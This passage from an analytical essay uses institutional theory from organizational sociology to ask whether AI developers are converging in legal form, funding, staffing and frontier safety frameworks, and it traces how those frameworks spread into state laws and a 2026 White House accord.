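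The shortage of studies that compare the pressures also limits what we can learn by combining results. Pursey Heugens and Michel Lander pooled well over a hundred studies in a 2009 meta-analysis and found that institutional pressures made organizations more alike, though the effects were modest. They also found that organizations that conformed tended to perform better, both in reputation and in more substantive measures. This counts against the view that organizations usually conform at the expense of their work. But if many of the original studies recorded coercion as mimicry, the pooled estimate for mimicry has the same problem, however large the sample.

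Schneiberg and Clemens similarly think that institutional research in general has shown convincingly that organizations respond to conditions in their field, but has done much less to show how. Like Beckert, they warn that these conditions can also make organizations less alike. In a study of hospitals offering inpatient psychiatric care, stronger institutional pressure could increase the differences between public, nonprofit and for-profit hospitals. If a regulator's demands affect each group differently, researchers who look only for a fall in variation might conclude that the regulator had no influence.

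### Signs to look for

The table lists the signs each mechanism should leave in the records if it acts alone. Real cases usually involve several mechanisms at once, and most of the signs are consistent with more than one explanation, so a study that checks three or four columns is much more informative than one that checks a single column. The last row is the null explanation.

| Mechanism | Exits and foundings | Timing | Who copies whom | Staff movement | If a rule behind the practice is repealed |
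|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive selection | Organizations without the feature close more often or attract fewer founders | Follows closures and foundings; individual organizations keep their form | No copying among existing organizations; founders may copy survivors | Makes little difference | Existing organizations stay as they are; the mix changes only if the rule had affected survival or founding |
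| Coercive pressure | Few exits if organizations can comply | Soon after a law or a funder's demand, with the most dependent organizations first | Those with the same regulator, funder or parent become alike, even without contact | Makes little difference, unless the rule requires certain specialists | Organizations drop whatever is costly, unless someone inside defends it |
| Mimetic pressure | No difference in exits needed | After visible adoption by others, especially when results are uncertain | Organizations follow successful or similar ones that they can observe | Can carry a practice from one organization to another | Organizations keep the practice until the ones they copy drop it |
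| Normative pressure | No difference in exits needed | After a profession adopts the practice or trained people arrive | Organizations that employ the same profession become alike, even in different industries | Adoption follows the hiring of people with the relevant training | Professionals keep the practice going and may defend it |
| Independent problem-solving | No difference in exits needed | When each organization meets the problem | Organizations with the same problem become alike, with or without contact | Makes little difference once the solution is widely known | Organizations keep the practice for as long as they have the problem |

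## AI developers as organizations

Company charters, financing deals and job changes leave a public record, so a researcher can look for most of these signs among AI developers. But the signs are harder to interpret than they are for cities or savings associations, because there are few developers, most are young, and several own stakes in one another.

### How alike the leading developers are

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, lists Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud as ordinary for-profit businesses in *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026). The last column below gives the institute's grades for governance and accountability from its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

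| Developer | Legal form | Who controls it | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | Its founders, with a trust that elects directors | B |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation | A nonprofit foundation | C |
| Google DeepMind | Unit of a for-profit company | Alphabet | C− |
| Meta | For-profit company | Its founder | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | Unit of a for-profit company | Alibaba | D− |
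| xAI | For-profit company | SpaceX | F |
| Z.ai | For-profit company | Shareholders | F |
| DeepSeek | For-profit company | The founder of a hedge fund | F |
| Mistral | For-profit company | Shareholders | F |

The two public benefit corporations are three steps apart on the grading scale, further apart than OpenAI and Meta, which are separated by two. The grades reflect the institute's own idea of good governance, but they suggest that two developers can have the same legal form and be run differently.

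AI developers, at least the American ones, are becoming more alike in how they raise money. SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February 2026, raised $75 billion when it went public in June, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. OpenAI has filed confidentially to go public, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams can instead draw on the profits of advertising businesses. The null explanation is enough here, because training large models costs more than private investors readily supply, and a developer without a rich parent company would probably turn to the stock market whatever its rivals did.

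Their products have also become more alike. OpenAI began in 2015 as a research lab with no products, and it built its first one in 2020 because it had to show investors that its technology could earn money. Google DeepMind changed later. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a former engineer who said that people hired before 2023 expected a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google." In 2025 the lab tightened its internal review of papers and began holding some back for six months so that competitors would not benefit.

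OpenAI's need for money explains its change fairly well, but it doesn't explain DeepMind's, because Google could have kept paying for research. Nolan attributes DeepMind's change to Google's effort to close the gap with OpenAI and Anthropic. This looks like the kind of competition Beckert described, in which rivals become more alike without any of them failing.

AI developers still differ in their customers and in how openly they release their models. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and xAI mainly to its early focus on business customers. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba are best known for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. This difference is not simply one between China and the United States, since Mistral and Meta have released such models too, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2025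 that the company wanted to make very capable models open.

There is much less evidence about internal teams. Nolan reports figures from the company Zeki Data, which used one list of job titles, including "research scientist," "research engineer" and "member of technical staff," for 20,900 technical staff at ten companies. This suggests a common division of labor. However, a list that broad could hide differences, such as whether safety researchers can delay a release.

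### Foundings and exits

The table lists some of the developers that have opened since late 2021. It leaves out most of China's startups and includes only the exits that drew the most attention.

| Developer | Launched | Where founders had worked | Exit or major loss of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 2021 | Google | Google rehired its founders and licensed its technology, August 2024 |
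| Inflection | 2022 | DeepMind, LinkedIn | Microsoft hired most of its staff and licensed its models, March 2024 |
| Adept | 2022 | OpenAI, Google | Amazon hired its leaders and licensed its technology, June 2024 |
| xAI | 2023 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | SpaceX bought it, February 2026 |
| Mistral | 2023 | DeepMind, Meta | |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | A Chinese hedge fund | |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | OpenAI | Meta hired its chief executive, 2025 |
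| Reflection AI | 2024 | DeepMind | |
| Thinking Machines | 2025 | OpenAI | Four co-founders left within a year |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 2026 | DeepMind | |
| Discovery Loop | 2026 | Google DeepMind | |

It is not clear that any of these companies failed. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI stayed in business after the deals but lost most of the people who had made them developers of leading models. Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, reported that xAI kept its models and much of its staff under a new owner. Whether these four cases show selection therefore depends on whether a researcher counts them as deaths or as changes of business and ownership.

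The four companies that left included both public benefit corporations and ordinary startups, as do those that remain. Inflection was a public benefit corporation, and so is Thinking Machines, which is still open. xAI was a benefit corporation for its first year. Adept and Character.AI were ordinary startups, like Mistral. Founders who had worked at Google or OpenAI are also common in both groups.

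Money is a better candidate for explaining the exits. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described xAI as having billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, much of it from Elon Musk's other businesses. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI also had to pay for expensive training without a large established business, which the companies that absorbed them all had. This could be competitive selection against developers that lack a steady source of income. But income is a resource, not a core feature like authority structure or technology, so the exits are weak evidence about which organizational forms survive.

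The exits could still make the population more uniform, because they leave fewer independent developers alongside the units of large technology firms. New startups have the opposite effect because they add independent developers. Several senior researchers, for example, left Google DeepMind in 2026 to found companies.

Failure-rate statistics cannot settle the matter with so few cases. Suppose five developers have form A and five have form B, and they fail at the same yearly rates as in the earlier example, 20% and 5%. Over three years, we would expect two or three A developers to fail, and perhaps one B developer. A standard test (Fisher's exact test, at the usual 5% level) would detect a difference only if at least four A developers and no B developers failed, or if all five A developers and one B developer failed. The chance of this is about 9%, even though A developers fail at four times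 the yearly rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a researcher would need roughly thirty developers of each form.

That calculation also assumes that each exit is a separate event. Microsoft, Amazon and Google made their deals within six months, and each deal combined hiring with a license, which let the buyer get the staff without buying the company. If one company copied another, or if all three were trying to avoid antitrust review, the exits were not independent and are closer to one observation than three. Hannan and Freeman's warning about applying their models to a handful of very large organizations fits AI developers well.

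### Who copied whom

The best place to look for imitation among leading AI developers is the spread of the public benefit corporation, because the form is rare elsewhere. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that only four of 96 American generative AI startups were nonprofits or benefit corporations. A corporate lawyer explained that such structures create friction for investors. Ordinary investor pressure should therefore have discouraged the leading developers from adopting the form.

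Anthropic was the first to adopt the public benefit corporation form. Its founders had left OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit controlling a for-profit company with a cap on investors' returns, but they did not copy that arrangement. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised Anthropic as outside counsel, report in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company organized itself as a public benefit corporation and then added a trust. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and at first elect one of its five directors, rising in stages to three. A large enough majority of stockholders can change these rules without the trustees' consent.

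Anthropic did keep one feature of OpenAI's design, letting people who don't profit from the company choose its directors. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic says it began working on the trust when the company was founded, and OpenAI's example would have been fresh in the founders' minds then. They could plausibly have taken the idea with them and rebuilt it in a form that investors would accept more easily. But they also believed that law and custom did not yet restrain AI companies, and anyone who believed that might have designed something similar.

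OpenAI later moved toward the same legal form. *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (2024) explains that the nonprofit had raised $137 million in cash donations, but by 2019 OpenAI expected to need about $10 billion, so it created the capped-profit company. By 2024 it needed still more, and investors wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness," so it proposed turning the for-profit company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares.

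This is coercive pressure in DiMaggio and Powell's sense, since OpenAI depended on the investors who wanted the change. However, it explains only the ordinary shares, not the type of corporation. Investors would presumably have accepted an ordinary corporation too, and many would have preferred one.

In a letter published in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (2025), Altman called the public benefit corporation "the standard for-profit structure for other AGI labs" and named OpenAI's rivals Anthropic and xAI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most work.) But xAI had given up the status a year earlier, in May 2024, so Anthropic was the only confirmed example of the two. The mistake is partly understandable, because xAI was still describing itself as a benefit corporation in court filings in May 2025, in a lawsuit against OpenAI, according to the Future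 of Life Institute.

The letter is good evidence that OpenAI wanted its new form to look normal, but weaker evidence that it chose the form because Anthropic had. OpenAI was defending a contested plan, and a company doing that will mention precedents wherever the idea came from. American law also offers few ways to combine ordinary shares with a binding statement of mission, so two companies that wanted both could arrive at the same form independently, as the cropping-up account would predict.

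A second source of pressure, state officials, made OpenAI less like its rivals. Former employees and charities had petitioned the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's control. After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge. Fortune (2025) noted that this would leave OpenAI as the only one of these public benefit corporations under a nonprofit's board. The company completed the restructuring in October 2025. During that restructuring, coercive pressure from investors pushed OpenAI toward a conventional structure, while coercive pressure from state officials helped preserve an unusual one.

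xAI is a simpler case of apparent imitation. It amended its charter to become a benefit corporation in April 2023, a month after its incorporation. The Decoder described the move as mirroring OpenAI and Anthropic, although only Anthropic had that legal form at the time. Thirteen months later xAI dropped the status without announcing it. As far as the public record shows, it paid no penalty with investors, which fits the view that they had never asked for the status.

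Because the form is easy to drop and hard to enforce, it could also be an example of decoupling. The law professor Ann Lipton told the Cyprus Mail (2025) that the only reason to choose it is "the declaration to the public." Delaware law requires directors to balance profit and mission but leaves the balance to them, and in practice shareholders decide how closely the company keeps to its mission. Experts the Associated Press interviewed for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) similarly thought Anthropic had wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society.

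Anthropic's trust looks like a stronger safeguard, but its power may also be limited. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic through a special class of share, and that they and employees can together overrule the trust. The legal form will be tested when the public purpose becomes expensive. If a public benefit corporation then makes the same choice as an ordinary company, its legal form will have made it more like Anthropic only in formal structure.

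### Chip makers, cloud providers and investors

Developers depend heavily on a few companies for computing power. Nvidia supplies most of the advanced chips, although Google and Amazon also design their own, and a handful of cloud providers own the data centers. Many of these companies also invest in the developers. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft had a 27% stake in OpenAI after its restructuring, and access to its technology through 2032. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, reports that about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue (what it spends to deliver its services) went to Microsoft.

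Anthropic has more suppliers, but some of them are the same. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists these deals, among others:

- In November 2025, Microsoft committed up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.
- In April 2026, Google and Broadcom agreed to supply chips.
- The same month, Amazon invested $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met certain milestones.

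Google owns about 14% of Anthropic, according to The State of AI, and competes with it for customers. Anthropic also rents computing power from SpaceX, which owns another rival, for a reported $1.25 billion a month.

DiMaggio and Powell hypothesize that organizations with the same sources of support will become more alike. Microsoft now has a stake in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so these two developers are a natural place to look for this effect. But the null explanation accounts equally well for their choice of suppliers, because anyone training a large model needs enormous numbers of chips and only a few companies can provide them. To show coercive pressure, we would need evidence that a supplier demanded some organizational feature, such as a particular committee or reporting procedure, and that its customers adopted it before other developers did. Published accounts of these deals mostly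 cover money, chips and access to technology.

The strongest effect may be indirect. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. The commitments equal about twelve years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic's revenue has been growing fast, so paying should not take that long, but a company with such large bills has to sell a great deal of AI regardless of its charter. Any developer with similar commitments would be under the same pressure to find large business customers, even if no supplier told it how to organize.

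Developers can also reduce their dependence on any one supplier. OpenAI's 2025 agreement ended Microsoft's exclusive right to provide its cloud services, and an analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge* said that Anthropic had deliberately spread its computing across several providers. Both companies now use several suppliers, but the obvious reason is to avoid relying on one, and each could have decided to do so independently.

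American export controls limit Chinese developers' access to the best Nvidia chips, which gives them more reason to use domestic hardware and to economize on training. If dependence on suppliers shapes developers, this should make Chinese and American companies less alike in how they build models, even if they sell similar products.

### Shared staff and the Frontier Model Forum

There is much better evidence that people move between developers. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% went to three rivals (25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI), according to the Zeki data that Nolan reports. An earlier analysis by the venture firm SignalFire, described in Fortune (2025), found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. The ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was almost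 eleven to one in Anthropic's favor.

Some people have worked at several of these companies. Noam Shazeer left Google to co-found Character.AI, returned to Google in the 2024 deal, and moved to OpenAI in June 2026. John Schulman co-founded OpenAI and worked briefly at Anthropic before joining the founding team of Thinking Machines, according to the encyclopedia entry *Thinking Machines Lab*. In *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (2026), Kahn and Goldman reported that Thinking Machines was already losing staff in January 2026. Lilian Weng, another of its co-founders and a former OpenAI vice president, later returned to OpenAI.

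Founders' careers show the same pattern. Every company in the table of new developers except DeepSeek had founders who had worked at Google, OpenAI or Meta. These founders could have brought with them ideas about how to organize research, what to publish and which risks to test for. But there were few other places to learn how to train a very large model, so we would expect most founders to come from the same companies even if they rejected how those companies worked.

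Fast growth makes the effect of new staff harder to predict. Zeki estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by 152% a year since 2022, OpenAI's by 97% and DeepMind's by 27%. At those rates, at least 60% of these staff at Anthropic would have joined within the past year, compared with 49% at OpenAI and 21% at DeepMind. The newcomers could bring their old employers' habits with them, or Anthropic could train them in its own, which would preserve the differences between companies. Testing this would require evidence of whether teams changed their practices after hiring from a particular rival, and Zeki's data only records where people went.

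Not everyone changes companies because of a shared professional outlook. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) mentions pay, access to computing power and the chance to own stock before a company goes public. According to one of its sources, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was worried that new recruits were coming for the money rather than the mission. People who move for money can still bring technical methods with them, but they may be less interested in defending either company's norms.

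The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing the developers have to a trade association. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in July 2023 to promote safe development of the most capable models, according to their statement, which Longterm Wiki reproduces. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, according to its timeline. It also publishes technical reports on frontier safety frameworks. DiMaggio and Powell expected professional norms to spread through organizations like this one.

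The *AI Safety Index* gave its four highest governance grades to the four Frontier Model Forum members it graded (Google counts through DeepMind). If membership had nothing to do with the grades, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. But the Forum's *Membership* page requires applicants to show a proven commitment to safety, so the companies may have been better governed before they joined. The graded members are also all large American companies, while four of the five others are Chinese or European. Comparing each member's practices before and after it joined would be more informative. Meta is the best case for this because it was not a founder and its joining date is known.

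## Deployment practices shared by AI developers

Frontier safety frameworks are the best-documented practice that AI developers share, because companies publish them with dates and version numbers. Most of their promises are conditional. If tests show that a model is close to a dangerous capability, such as helping someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, the developer must add safeguards. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic began applying stricter safeguards to some of its models. These included classifiers that block content that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

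### From one framework to twelve

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In a post introducing the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped to start a "race to the top," with other developers introducing similar policies. It reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both did so "within a few months." That is accurate for OpenAI, which took three months, but DeepMind took eight, and governments had become involved by then.

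| Date | Companies | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its policy | |
| October–November 2023 | | President Biden signs an executive order on AI safety; Britain hosts an international AI safety summit |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a framework | |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes a framework; sixteen companies promise to have one | Britain and South Korea host a summit in Seoul |
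| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and others publish frameworks | France hosts a summit in Paris, the deadline for the Seoul promise |
| July 2025 | | The EU publishes its code of practice |
| September 2025 | | California enacts SB 53 |
| December 2025 | Twelve companies have frameworks | New York enacts the RAISE Act |
| September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House accord | President Trump signs it too |

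The count of twelve comes from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Four more companies joined the Seoul commitments after the summit, bringing the total to twenty. Of those twenty, one (5%) had a framework in September 2023, three (15%) had one when the summit opened, and twelve (60%) had one by December 2025.

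All twelve companies were already operating in September 2023, so in terms of Price's formula, this rise came entirely from existing organizations adopting a framework, not from competitive selection.

The burst of publications in February 2025 looks like a response to the deadline, since companies that were only copying one another would probably have published on more scattered dates. A promise to governments is a mild form of coercive pressure, and this one was only partly effective. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that still had no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai). IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

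None of these companies appears to have failed for lack of a framework. Mistral and Z.ai are still competing. Inflection lost most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024, but that was two months before the Seoul summit. DeepSeek did not sign the commitments and is still in business. xAI published a framework but still became part of SpaceX.

It is harder to tell whom the early adopters copied. METR had introduced the idea before Anthropic tried it, so the first three developers could all have taken it from METR. Anthropic sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels, modeled loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use. OpenAI writes about High and Critical capabilities, and DeepMind about Critical Capability Levels. All three make the same kind of conditional promise in different terms, which is some evidence that OpenAI and DeepMind drew on METR rather than Anthropic, although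 a company that copies a direct competitor has good reason to change the labels.

In either case, somebody was promoting the practice, and Anthropic openly hoped others would imitate it. This resembles the campaigning that Powell later said the 1983 article had omitted.

Uncertainty about how to measure danger also favored imitation, because a respected competitor's policy is an easy place to start. Anthropic admits that its capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, but those tests are not enough to show that the risk is high.

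### What the frameworks have in common

METR first compared frameworks in August 2024, when it found the same nine elements in all three it studied. The table gives its December 2025 count for twelve frameworks.

| Element | Number that include it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 | |
| Plans for updating the framework | 12 | |
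| Protection of model weights from theft | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| A schedule for testing | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that try to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

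Developers have become more alike in that more of them now have a framework, but the frameworks differ more from one another than they used to. Early frameworks included all nine elements on METR's list, and the average has since fallen to 7.4. METR drew the list from early frameworks, so the count mainly measures how closely later ones resemble them.

The elements that every framework includes are among the easiest to promise. A company can commit to oversight and periodic updates without giving up anything specific. A condition for halting development could force it to give up a product, and a third of the frameworks include no such condition. We would expect this from Boxenbaum and Jonsson's review, since organizations that adopt a practice late and under pressure are less likely to carry it out fully. But some of the thinner frameworks may suit the companies that wrote them. Nvidia mainly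 sells chips, and Cohere's framework focuses on risks such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

The frameworks of the six companies that had joined the Frontier Model Forum by May 2024 contain an average of 8.8 of METR's nine elements, and those of the other six companies contain an average of 6. This difference could be due to normative pressure, since the Forum publishes reports on how to write frameworks. However, METR drew its list of elements from frameworks written by three of the Forum's founding members. The framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company outside the Forum, has all nine elements, so a company could learn what a full framework looks like by reading the published ones.

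The frameworks are more alike in the dangers they cover. Eleven of the twelve cover biological or chemical weapons, and at least ten cover cyberattacks. Only six explicitly list the possibility that AI will automate AI research.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with international standards for managing risk, such as ISO 31000, which companies in many industries use. The five frameworks have the same general structure. Under each, the company lists certain severe risks in advance, sets thresholds, tests its models against them and ties the results to safeguards or release decisions.

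The differences are mostly in who decides and how:

- **Responsibility:** Anthropic gives a Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive the final say on whether some safeguards are sufficient. At OpenAI and Google, committees have much of the responsibility, and at Microsoft executive officers do.
- **Thresholds:** OpenAI has two levels for each risk. Meta defines its thresholds by how much a model would help someone carry out a particular attack.
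- **Outside review:** Anthropic and Microsoft describe seeking comments from experts, while OpenAI also refers to third-party evaluations and stress tests.
- **Decisions:** Meta ties each risk level to one of three outcomes, which are to stop development, withhold the model or release it. Microsoft assesses the risk both before and after it adds safeguards.

Ziosi and colleagues suggest that some of this variation reflects the companies' structures. Anthropic and OpenAI mainly develop AI, whereas Google, Microsoft and Meta have many other products and must fit a new procedure into larger hierarchies. This would resemble hospitals that adopt the same infection policy but assign its implementation to different departments.

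### Evidence of copying in the text

Comparing the AI frameworks with older standards helps test the null explanation. A company managing a severe risk on its own could have started from ISO 31000, which would have meant defining risk, justifying its thresholds and estimating the likelihood and severity of each harm. Aviation does this with numbers, allowing less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the AI frameworks tend to leave the definition of risk implicit, describe thresholds in words and rarely justify them.

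Companies working separately would be unlikely to leave out the same things, so these shared gaps suggest a common source. The gaps are not conclusive evidence, because the companies also had the same scientific limitations. Nobody has a billion hours of experience with dangerous AI models, and the older standards predate general-purpose AI.

OpenAI and Meta use nearly the same criteria to decide which risks their frameworks include. OpenAI asks whether a risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable." Meta asks whether it is plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Two companies could easily decide separately to focus on severe risks, but they are unlikely to have separately chosen the phrase "instantaneous or irremediable." One may have borrowed from the other, or both may have drawn on discussions in the Frontier Model Forum,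 to which both belong.

Companies have been less willing to copy one another's most demanding practices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve frameworks and calculated that a company that adopted the best practices of all its peers would score 54%. This was triple the median score, which implies a median of about 18%. The better practices were public, so other companies could have copied them. This fits DiMaggio and Powell's idea that organizations copy one another to look legitimate, since having a framework may be enough for that, but it also fits cost-cutting.

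All of these comparisons date from 2025, and the documents keep changing. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them since February 2026, when the company rewrote its commitments.

### From company policy to law

Governments took up the frameworks in 2025. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, gave developers of the most capable models only broad duties, such as assessing and reducing risks. A voluntary code of practice contains the details. It calls for measurable risk tiers defined by a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Developers had been using such tiers since 2023.

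California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. New York's RAISE Act is similar. Both apply to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million and models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The EU's main threshold is 10²⁵ operations, but it can also designate smaller models.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary commitments up to June 2026. All nine called for developers to publish a safety framework and to assess and mitigate risks. CSIS concluded that the strictest American bills had failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law." The dates support this conclusion, since twelve companies had frameworks by December 2025 and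 most of them had published theirs before California or New York passed its law. Companies therefore mostly adopted frameworks through imitation before legal coercion began.

The bills went through a process much like selection. California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, died when the governor vetoed it in 2024. Other bills survived by changing:

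| Provision | Where it appeared | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown of a model | SB 1047 | No later American bill in the study includes it |
| Duties for companies that supply computing power | SB 1047 | SB 53 and RAISE apply only to developers |
| Mandatory evaluation by outsiders | Drafts of SB 53 and RAISE | Optional in both laws, but mandatory in Illinois' S.B. 315 |
| Duty to withhold models that pose too much risk | A draft of RAISE | Legislators removed it |
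| Protection for whistleblowers | SB 53 and a draft of RAISE | California kept it, New York removed it |

After California passed SB 53, an AI law that industry could accept, New York and Massachusetts moved toward the same approach. According to CSIS, SB 53 may have had a "lock-in effect." Legislators apparently copied a law that had already passed, just as developers had copied existing frameworks.

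However, "mirror industrial practice" slightly overstates the similarity, because the laws that passed follow companies' promises to publish a framework more closely than their promises to halt deployment or withhold models. By METR's count, nine of the twelve frameworks already included conditions for halting deployment, and the Seoul signatories had promised to withhold models whose risks were unacceptable. New York dropped a legal duty to withhold dangerous models, even though it would have matched what most of these companies said they would do.

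SB 53 may indirectly restore some of this, because it requires developers to comply with their own frameworks. A developer that ignored a condition in its framework for halting deployment could be breaking the law. But developers write their own frameworks and can revise them, so the law also gives them a reason to avoid precise promises. Vagueness was already one of the main complaints in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which noted that it is hard to tell whether companies have kept their commitments.

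CSIS describes "coevolution" rather than a simple sequence from company practice to law, with the same companies, academics and civil society groups working on several sets of rules at once. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice chair of another EU group and co-wrote a report on frontier AI policy that California's governor had commissioned. Anthropic published its own proposal for a transparency law while legislators were debating theirs.

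Coercion may not simply have followed imitation. Biden's executive order came out a month after Anthropic's policy and before any other company's framework, so OpenAI and DeepMind may have been preparing for regulation as well as following a competitor. Companies that help write a law are also not simply under pressure from it, and a developer that already has a framework has an interest in making its rivals pay for one too.

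To tell whether the laws themselves had an effect, we would have to look at companies that had no framework when a law began to apply to them. There may be very few in the United States. By CSIS's estimate, only OpenAI and xAI had models above the SB 53 thresholds in the spring of 2026, and both already had frameworks. The true number may be higher, since Anthropic publishes a separate compliance framework for these laws. Mistral, a French company, is a better test because it had no published framework as of December 2025 and the European thresholds are lower.

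The content of the frameworks did not yet show much sign of European influence. The EU code covers large-scale manipulation of the public, which the American laws leave out. If the code were shaping the frameworks, most companies that sell in Europe should include manipulation in theirs. In METR's list of the risks each framework covers, only Google DeepMind's and Nvidia's included it. However, the code was then only five months old, and companies may deal with its requirements in separate documents.

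### The White House accord

Companies also helped write their own rules in the accord of September 29, 2026. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began thinking about it during a state dinner the week before, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg circulated the draft and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. The one-page text had no penalties or timetable.

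Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord to police their own AI development. Their leaders promised strong internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the same day that he would not support "guardrails" on AI, although the accord left open the possibility of turning its steps into law.

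DiMaggio and Powell wrote that coercive pressure can feel like an invitation to collude, which seems to fit a pledge that an executive drafts and a president signs. The companies may also have hoped that the pledge would prevent stricter rules. All six signatories were among the twelve companies that METR counted as having frameworks, if xAI's framework is treated as SpaceX's, so the pledge brought in no company without one.

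The dates came later. On December 3, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the White House announced what the companies had agreed to do. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines:

- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls.
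- By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

The controls are supposed to ensure, among other things, that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitments are still voluntary. A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

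For audits, unlike frameworks, a legal requirement came before the companies' agreement. Industry opposition had helped remove mandatory outside evaluation from New York's bill, and California had dropped it too. Illinois then made it compulsory, in a bill that CSIS lists as approved by June 2026, three months before the accord. The companies may have agreed to auditors partly because they expected to need them anyway. An auditor that a company chooses itself, with no penalties and no completion date, is also easier to accept than one required by law.

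Microsoft and Amazon are a useful comparison because their leaders attended the White House lunch but did not sign the accord, although both companies have fairly full frameworks. If all six signatories hire auditors by the end of December and these two do not, the accord probably made a difference. If Microsoft and Amazon hire auditors at about the same time, imitation or the Illinois law would be a better explanation. The deadlines have not arrived, so no company can have failed for missing them.

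Developers cannot copy every arrangement with the government. In August 2026, the leading companies agreed to a voluntary system that lets the government review their models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the terms were not public, which had annoyed smaller developers. They could hardly imitate a procedure they had not seen. If secret terms become normal, the large developers could become more alike while the gap between them and small developers grows.

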